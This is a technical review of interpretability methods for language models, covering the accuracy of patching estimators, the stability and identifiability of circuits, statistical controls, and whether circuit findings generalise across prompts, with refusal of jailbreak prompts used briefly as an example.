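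This is the best evidence that testing generalisation can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one when fitting a flexible map cannot. It doesn't show how the trained model encodes the concept, because both classes of map passed to some degree. The RevNet's higher score could mean that the encoding is partly nonlinear, or that the map itself performs part of the computation in a way that carries over to new names.

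Generalisation also fails to exclude parasite features, because they rely on regular features of a model's activations and not on memorised examples.

### Nonlinear methods in the shared task

In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition based on the *MIB* benchmark, only one team entered the track for locating variables. It submitted two methods, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* attributes their gains to nonlinear, low-dimensional projections.

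Using few dimensions limits how much information a swap can move, but a nonlinear map can still pack a great deal into one coordinate, as the first step of the proof shows. The score depends only on whether swaps succeed, so it favours flexible maps whether or not they match how the model encodes the concept. The hidden test set for IOI offers some protection against this, because its names and objects don't appear in the public data. Sutter and colleagues' untrained model failed a similar test with new names.

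For addition, a stronger test than trying new sums would be to run the submitted methods on an untrained copy of the model, and then with a false algorithm in which a carry adds 3 instead of 10. A nonlinear map that succeeded with the real carry but failed both tests would be much better evidence that the model stores the carry nonlinearly.

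## How reliable are the estimated effects?

A patching experiment measures one mediator's effect on one pair of prompts exactly, but every mediator needs its own run of the model. This takes little compute for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections (edges) between the model's components. Patching each edge on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take over 32 million runs. Many studies therefore estimate the effects from gradients, average the estimates over a sample of prompts, and keep the highest-scoring edges as a circuit. The circuit can be wrong because the estimates are poor or the sample is unrepresentative. Even if both are good, a different circuit may fit just as well.

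### Slope times activation difference

Let f(m) be the outcome of a clean run in which we set the mediator to m and let the later layers respond. If m is the clean value and m' the counterfactual one, the exact effect of noising is

NIE = f(m) − f(m')

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the curve f with its tangent at the clean value:

f(m') ≈ f(m) + f'(m) · (m' − m)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

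NIE ≈ f'(m) · (m − m')

The estimate is the slope times the difference in activation. If the mediator is a vector, the estimate is the dot product of the gradient and that difference. The method is fast because backpropagation computes the slopes for all activations in one backward pass, so two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every mediator in the model.

The tangent approximates the curve well only if the curve is nearly straight between the two values. Suppose f(m) = tanh(m), an S-shaped function that levels off near 1, and the mediator is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The exact effect is 0.999. But the slope at 4 is only 0.0013, so the estimate is 0.0013 × 4 = 0.005, about half a percent of the true effect. The slope at the counterfactual value is 1, so using it gives an estimate of 4, about four times the true effect.

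When an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its softmax levels off and the gradient through it becomes small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in AtP*, identify this as one reason attribution patching misses effects. They recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only for the later steps. Large positive and negative effects can also nearly cancel in the estimate, so they drop parts of the backward pass to reduce this cancellation.

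### Averaging the slope along a path

Hanna and colleagues' remedy is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in K steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the slopes:

estimate = (m − m') · (1/K) · Σ (slope on blend k)

EAP-IG averages the slopes at five steps. If the mediator in the example moves evenly from 0 to 4, the slopes at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4 average 0.15, so the estimate is 4 × 0.15 = 0.60. This is still 40% too low, but more steps would bring it closer to 0.999. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching, although exact patching scores sometimes gave better circuits than either.

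In a real network, mediators don't change at an even rate as the prompts are blended. Suppose the outcome equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. In the first half of the path the activation rises from 0 to 1, where the slope is 1, and in the second half it rises from 1 to 4, where the slope is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of 0.5 by the total change of 4 and gets 2, although the outcome rose by only 1. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead use CEAP, which multiplies each slope by the activation's change during that step and gets 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1. When several branches simply add, EAP-IG can rank them in the wrong order, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that CEAP always gives a higher score to the branch with the larger patching effect.

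Blending the prompts also changes the bypass, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate the NIE alone. Suppose the outcome is the mediator's value times the bypass's value, and both are 0 on the counterfactual prompt and 1 on the clean one. The NIE is 1 and the PIE is 0. The outcome's slope with respect to the mediator equals the bypass's value, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path, so with many steps EAP-IG gives 0.5. Here EAP-IG splits the interaction equally between the mediator and the bypass, while attribution patching in the clean run gives the exact NIE.

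### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but changes how that pass treats nonlinear steps. It replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input, and it treats the divisor in a normalisation step as a constant.

In the tanh example, the ratio at 4 is 0.999 / 4 ≈ 0.25, and multiplying by the difference of 4 gives 0.999, the exact effect. This works because RelP follows the straight line from the origin to the clean point, and the curve also passes through the origin. If the counterfactual value is 2, the line and the curve are far apart there, and RelP greatly overstates the effect:

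| Clean value | Counterfactual value | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients (5 steps) | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.500 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both fast methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the names swap roles. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the exact effects for some of their eight models.

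| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP is usually better, and it turns a useless estimate into a good one for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 large. But its correlations are only moderate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so good agreement in a small model doesn't justify trusting RelP in a larger one.

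### How far the methods disagree

Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on the same six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for components on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

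Two circuits of equal size share about 37% of their components if their index is 0.23, and about 72% if it is 0.56. The circuits also differ in the kinds of components they contain. In Gemma 2 2B's circuit for IOI, attention heads make up 5% of the components under EAP-IG and 81% under RelP.

Some of this disagreement may arise because the two methods estimate different effects. Li and Subramani computed RelP on the counterfactual prompt, so it estimates the effect of denoising, whereas EAP-IG averages over states between the two prompts. If interactions are large, the two methods would differ even if both were perfectly accurate. Exact patching of a sample of components would show how much of the gap comes from interactions.

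The circuits also differ in how much the model depends on them. Removing an EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy more than removing random components of the same number and type, by a margin equal to 56% of normal accuracy. For RelP the margin was 11%. EAP-IG circuits contain many MLP blocks that the model needs for almost any task, so the larger margin doesn't show that EAP-IG estimates effects more accurately. For circuits of individual neurons, the two methods had similar margins (49% and 50%).

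### How much does the sample of prompts matter?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable EAP-IG circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Their tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. They first used exact patching on every edge in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

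The variation in the exact effects is real, since an edge can matter more on some prompts than on others, but it makes the average less certain. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That would hardly matter for an edge with a score far above the cut-off, but edges near the cut-off can easily swap ranks.

To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the prompts in the original dataset. They also ran it on newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

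| What changed | Mean Jaccard overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did, possibly because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it has less variety than a fresh dataset of the same size. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it excludes subject–verb agreement, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher find far less overlap between circuits for different sentence templates.

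Next, they held the data fixed and varied the settings, including how they estimated slopes, how they combined scores and which replacement value they used. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of the seven circuits had an error of about 0.20, yet one of those six had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. This is partly due to size, since that circuit had 10 edges and the typical one had 28, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 0.36. For IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, but those circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that work.

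A better estimator can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits each method found across the samples. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful.

They also studied the extreme scores that Miller and colleagues had seen on single prompts, where the full model's response is close to zero. Their measure is

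unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's response ÷ model's response)|

where the response is how much the output changes between the two prompts. Suppose the model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21. The unfaithfulness is 20, although the responses differ by only 0.20. If the model's response is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.50, the gap is larger but the unfaithfulness is only 0.375. In the experiments, the extreme scores likewise came mostly from prompts on which the model itself barely responded. Reporting the plain difference alongside the ratio would make such cases easy to recognise.

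### Many circuits in one small network

More prompts and better estimators reduce sampling error, but they don't help us choose between circuits that fit equally well. A result is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every alternative. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested identifiability on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

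They first listed every possible subnetwork and ran each one by itself. Of these, 85 gave only correct answers. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several interpretations. A neuron that adds two binary inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. If we count every value above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we count only values above 1.5, it computes "and". The total therefore includes many interpretations that differ in just one gate.

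They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry its variables. They tested only two algorithms for XOR but found 159 placements of their variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps doesn't explain this result, because these placements used simple groups of neurons.

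The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one answer. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

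We can't extrapolate these counts to language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model learns far more tasks, but it also has many more parts that could form rival circuits. The experiments show that an explanation can score perfectly on the usual tests without being the only one that does.

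How much this matters depends on the purpose. Any circuit that works may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a model's behaviour, but someone who claims to have found the model's own algorithm needs evidence against the alternatives.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

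*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, and demonstrates it using 300 sentences from film reviews and a BERT model with random weights. Some directions in the model's activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, although the model had learned nothing. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these weak correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the same activations also predicted the label better than chance, which multiple testing wouldn't explain. The classifier probably succeeded because random layers still pass on information about which words are in the sentence.

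The paper lists similar findings for other methods. Maps of the most influential parts of an image can look plausible even after the network's weights are randomised, and sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers. It also cites circuits found in random networks and Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps for untrained models.

Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer about the network, which forms of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

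L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For an alignment between an algorithm and a network, the questions are swaps, D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e). A study would report the lowest error found and its uncertainty. If several explanations have the same error, it would report all of them and not pick one arbitrarily.

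This framework distinguishes problems that can look alike. If the error is high, no allowed explanation fits. If the confidence interval is wide, the study needs more data. If rival explanations fit equally well, the study needs different questions, because more data of the same kind can't separate them. Even a small, precise error is misleading if the study measured the wrong quantity, such as whether a classifier can read a concept from the activations when the claim is that the model uses that concept.

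### Checks a study can run

Confidence intervals show how much an average might change with another sample of similar prompts. If an effect has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60 over 100 prompts, its standard error is 0.06 and its 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.42. For circuits, researchers can resample the scores they already have for each prompt without running the model again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average in their own experiments was 0.561.

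A confidence interval can be narrow even when the estimator is biased. In the tanh example, attribution patching would give about 0.005 on every similar prompt, so the interval would be narrow and the wrong answer would look reliable. To detect such errors, we can patch some of the mediators exactly. Patching the top-ranked ones catches false positives, but finding missed effects requires a sample of the rest. If we patch 300 randomly chosen low-ranked edges exactly and find no effect above a given size, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of low-ranked edges have an effect that large, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. In GPT-2 small, 1% could still be about 320 edges. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-ranked components together, which covers more components per run, though opposing effects within a group may cancel.

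A circuit's faithfulness score can be compared with the scores of random circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns this comparison into a formal test by counting how often a candidate circuit does worse than a random one. Suppose we want to show that a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of its size. If that were false, its chance of beating 29 random circuits in a row would be below 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, so 29 wins out of 29 are enough at the usual 5% level. But most random circuits probably work badly, so beating them doesn't show that the circuit is unique or specific to the task. For example, Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits beat random controls but were not specific to the task.

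Researchers can also turn the untrained-network control into a formal test. They run the whole analysis on B randomised copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised copies of the model, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Randomising every weight is a weak test for a large patching effect, because an untrained model barely responds to the change of prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at one layer, using a partly trained model, or resetting a single block, much as Makelov and colleagues did. None of these comparisons is sure to expose parasite features, which rely on regularities the network learned in training.

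Correcting for multiple tests matters whenever a study runs many tests and reports the significant results. At the 5% level, testing 144 heads with no real effects would give about 7 false positives, and testing 32,491 edges would give about 1,600. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each head would need a p-value below 0.00035. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Neither method measures whether an effect is large enough to matter. Almost every component of a network has some tiny effect, so with enough prompts nearly all of them will be statistically significant. A study should therefore also set a minimum effect size.

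None of these corrections or controls can show which of two circuits is correct when both fit equally well. Researchers need an intervention that should have different effects depending on which circuit is correct. For example, if later layers use the neuron that adds its two inputs as "or", setting it to 1 should have the same effect as setting it to 2, but if they use it as "and", setting it to 1 should have the same effect as setting it to 0. The network may do neither, in which case both readings are wrong.

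## Do the results hold for other inputs?

Suppose an attention head has an effect of +1 on half the prompts in a study and −1 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 with 100 prompts, and from about −0.02 to 0.02 with 10,000. More data makes the head look more certainly irrelevant, although it affects the output on every prompt. A search that keeps the components with the largest average effects would discard it.

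In the IOI task, a head would behave this way if it always raised the score of the name that came first, which helps when that name is the answer and hurts when it isn't. Splitting the prompts by name order would reveal the pattern. The average absolute effect, which is 1, would show that the plain average is misleading, but not which prompts differ.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of them are of the first kind, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Two studies of the same head could therefore correctly report averages of 0 and 0.6.

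### How much do circuits vary between examples?

Li and Subramani measured this variation by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

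An example's circuit was its top 10% of units, and a task's circuit, as before, was the units found in at least half of its examples' circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To test whether a circuit was specific to its task, the researchers removed it by setting its units to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. The specificity gap is the fall from removing a task's own circuit minus the average fall from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

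| Units | Estimation method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but hardly recur. Both estimation methods show this contrast, although they often identify different components as important.

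The heads and blocks recur largely because the model relies on many of them for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, giving it 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani also separated each pair of circuits into shared and unshared parts. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Addition lost 95% of its accuracy when its unshared components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%, so a component circuit can occasionally be specific to one task.

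The low figure for neurons may partly reflect the cut-off. Each example's circuit contained between about 23,000 and 35,000 neurons, and many near the cut-off may have had almost equal scores, so small changes could alter which ones were included. However, neurons were reused far less than components at every circuit size from 1% to 30%. Their reuse was also well above chance, since if 10% of neurons were selected at random 1,000 times, almost none would appear in half of the selections. The neurons that recurred mattered for most tasks, but not for IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

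These results show that conclusions about shared circuits depend on the unit studied. Two tasks can use different information in the same MLP block, and removing the block destroys both kinds of information, so a shared block is weak evidence of a shared computation. Similarly, high reuse between two examples of one task shows that both need the block, but the block may compute something different in each. A neuron circuit better captures what distinguishes a task, but a list of neurons from one set of examples will describe the next example poorly.

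Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons rather than offering a compromise. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and they recurred only slightly more often. Directions learned for a particular variable might offer a compromise, but Li and Subramani did not test them. They also did not study larger models or multi-step tasks, where the trade-off could differ.

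### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

A common summary of the IOI circuit is a three-step algorithm: list the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs more than once, and output the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. One version of the sentence about John and Mary inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. On both, GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", though by a smaller margin than on the original prompts (see the table for logit differences).

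| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the full model on prompts that the circuit's supposed algorithm can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to their test method. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path into the Duplicate Token Heads, because no other token mattered on the original prompts. The test replaces every path outside the circuit with mean activations, including the path that would mark "Mary" as repeated. The S-Inhibition Heads then receive a repetition signal about "John" alone, and steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", the wrong answer. The S-Inhibition Head L8H6 attends about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John" in the full model, but more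 than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same 26 heads. The circuits needed only ten extra connections for the second "Mary" and ten more for the third, and they recovered 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. The search also found a head, L2H2, that attends mainly to whichever name comes first. The model did better when that name was "Mary", so its performance depended on name order even within one sentence format.

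The list of heads thus generalized well, unlike the algorithm that researchers had proposed to explain what the heads do. The original circuit's score of 0.895 did not reveal this problem because the original prompts only ever repeat one name.

### Same heads, different signals

Reusing a head doesn't guarantee that it receives the same information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for each prompt from a single run, with no patching and no counterfactual prompt. Their method starts from a head's attention score for a pair of tokens,

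score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d is the residual stream at the token that attends, x_s is the stream at the token it attends to, and Ω is a matrix computed from the head's weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, so the score becomes a sum over separate channels. Each earlier component may write to each channel. The method estimates how much each of these contributions raises the head's attention weight, then removes the largest ones in turn until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend there. Repeating the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals gives a circuit.

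IOI circuits traced this way formed distinct clusters. The clusters corresponded to the order of the names in GPT-2 small and to smaller details of wording in Pythia-160M. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. When they gave models the task in four languages, the components were largely the same, but the signals were often specific to one language.

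This helps explain how the model could use all 26 IOI heads on prompts that the original algorithm can't solve. The evidence is indirect, though, because the method selects signals by their effect on attention, not on the output. As a check, Franco and colleagues removed some of the selected signals, which often changed performance on IOI as well.

### One faithful circuit from two mechanisms

Circuit searches usually average scores over all the prompts before choosing connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the prompts require different mechanisms. They mixed addition and entity binding prompts in equal parts and searched for a single circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box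 C, and the model must name the object in one of the boxes. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches a model with everything replaced.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

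The mixed circuit works on both tasks, but it isn't a mechanism the two tasks share. Of its connections, 15% occurred only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A reader couldn't tell from the scores in the last row alone that the circuit combined two others.

Researchers rarely mix addition with boxes and keys, so it matters more whether the same problem can go unnoticed within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the uncertainty in the test scores.

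| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Most of the pairs (101) came from entity binding, but the share that transferred was no higher for IOI. Faithfulness sometimes fell sharply. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

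Failure in both directions is the best evidence for separate mechanisms, but it occurred in only seven pairs. Success in only one direction may mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. The threshold for failure also doesn't account for variation between searches, and a second search on fresh prompts of the same variant might have found a somewhat different circuit.

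### When different circuits do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured that variation between searches. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, for example producing D after A B C D … A B C. The five conditions differed only in how common the words were in the training data. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits, and the circuits for rarer words were systematically larger.

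Tests across conditions found no reliable difference in what the circuits did. Connections found in only one frequency band's circuit also helped on the other bands. The core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated searches within one band found different connections that served the same function.

A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have found a difference. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. A cue in the task selected which rule to use. The tests correctly detected that the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as in structure.

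The way researchers run a circuit can also hide differences. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, even the ones the search rejected. Keeping them all raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The two sets of results are compatible. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the steps of a copying task, but moving the queried object from first to eighth place may change how the model finds it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running each circuit on the other group's prompts, but not by comparing lists of connections. They also need to repeat the search within each group to learn how much variation to expect.

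Rai and colleagues propose using the scores to find groups that nobody knows in advance. They record which connections matter most on each example, compress the record to 20 numbers, cluster the examples, and search for a circuit in each cluster. In mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. The clusters also separated the variants well in the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction. In four of those pairs, there was a clear division between the prompts on which each circuit worked. Random groups showed a division for two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering can therefore suggest groups, but researchers still have to check them by running each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts.

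### When the topic varies with the concept

A set of prompts can also mislead if two properties of the prompts are correlated. Suppose a researcher looking for neurons that cause toxic responses has 100 prompts about politics and 100 about cooking. The model gives toxic responses to 40 of the politics prompts and 10 of the cooking prompts. One neuron is active on 80 of the politics prompts and 20 of the cooking prompts, but within each topic its activity is unrelated to toxicity.

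| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses, politics | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Toxic responses, cooking | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Total | 34% | 16% |

The gap of 18 points comes entirely from the topic. One remedy is to weight each prompt by

P(neuron's state) / P(neuron's state | topic)

The neuron is active on half of all prompts, but on 80% of the political ones and 20% of the cooking ones. A political prompt that activates it therefore gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and a cooking prompt that activates it gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. After weighting, both topics count equally in each column, and the rate of toxic responses is 25% whether or not the neuron is active.

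Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, extend this idea to mediation. They want the expected toxicity when the model receives prompt q but an MLP block has the activation it would have on prompt q'. They estimate it from ordinary runs, without patching, by reweighting the responses. If n is the block's activation and x the topic, their weight is equivalent to

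[f(n | q', x) / f(n | q, x)] · [f(q) / f(q | x)]

where f is a probability density. The first factor gives more weight to activations that are typical of q', and the second removes the association between prompt and topic.

Fotouhi and colleagues applied the method to Bloomz-1B7 and Phi-3-mini, using a standard set of prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3's as toxic. After the adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly over the MLP blocks, especially in Bloomz. They conclude that toxicity is less localised than it first appears.

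The experiments are preliminary and support this conclusion only weakly. The topics were three automatically generated clusters, and their toxicity rates in Bloomz ranged only from 6.6% to 8.7%. The first factor in the weight is also a problem. A prompt completely determines its activations, so the density f(n | q, x) is zero for every value of n but one, and the ratio breaks down. Fotouhi and colleagues reduce this problem by compressing prompts and activations to 25 dimensions. They leave to future work the direct check of disabling the identified units and seeing whether toxicity falls.

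Patching avoids the statistical difficulty, but a difference in topic can still confound the result. If the clean prompt is a political insult and the counterfactual is a polite recipe, the patch measures the combined effect of changing toxicity and topic. To isolate the effect of toxicity, a study should use pairs of prompts that share a topic, and report effects separately for each topic in case they differ.

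### When should a result carry over?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability studies should state the exact quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions they allow, and the rival explanations that their evidence can't distinguish. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, and researchers can ask three kinds of question about it.

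| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do activations in a layer predict refusal? | An outside classifier can read refusal from the layer | Whether the model uses that information |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change works on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal) |
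| On a prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, which change would have produced a refusal? | A statement about that one run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

They hold that patching answers the second question and that the third needs further assumptions about what stays fixed. That is too cautious when the prompt is fixed and the model runs without random sampling, because the analyst can rerun the jailbroken prompt with the changed activation. It is harder to generalize from one prompt, or one set of prompts, to others.

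For this step, Joshi and colleagues turn to transportability, the part of causal inference that deals with applying an effect measured in one population to another. In the simplest case, prompts fall into groups z, and the effect depends on the prompt only through its group. Then

effect on new prompts = Σ (effect in group z) · (share of new prompts in group z)

Suppose that adding a certain vector to the activations raises the refusal rate by 70 percentage points on direct requests and by 10 points on requests disguised as role-play. If 90% of the test prompts are direct, the average effect is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64 points. If only 30% of requests after release are direct, the average effect would fall to 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 10 = 28 points. The same formula gives the averages of 0 and 0.6 for the head at the start of this section.

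The prediction fails if the groups omit something that changes the effect. For example, the vector might encode an abrupt writing style that usually accompanies refusal, and work only when the request is short. A researcher who lists this rival explanation knows to test long requests too. The formula also gives no prediction for a kind of jailbreak the study never tried, because the effect in that group is unknown.

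So far the proposal is more a vocabulary than a test. It includes no method for identifying the right groups, and Joshi and colleagues leave open whether transportability can predict which prompts an edit to a model will work on. They studied the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers, classifying them mostly with language models as annotators, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods justified. That doesn't establish how many of the findings would fail on other inputs.

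A researcher could test the idea by measuring an effect in several groups of prompts, publishing the predicted average for a new mixture, and then running the new mixture. Rai and colleagues' variants would suit a harder test, in which the researcher predicts which circuits will transfer and in which direction.

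## Do the results hold for other models and after further training?

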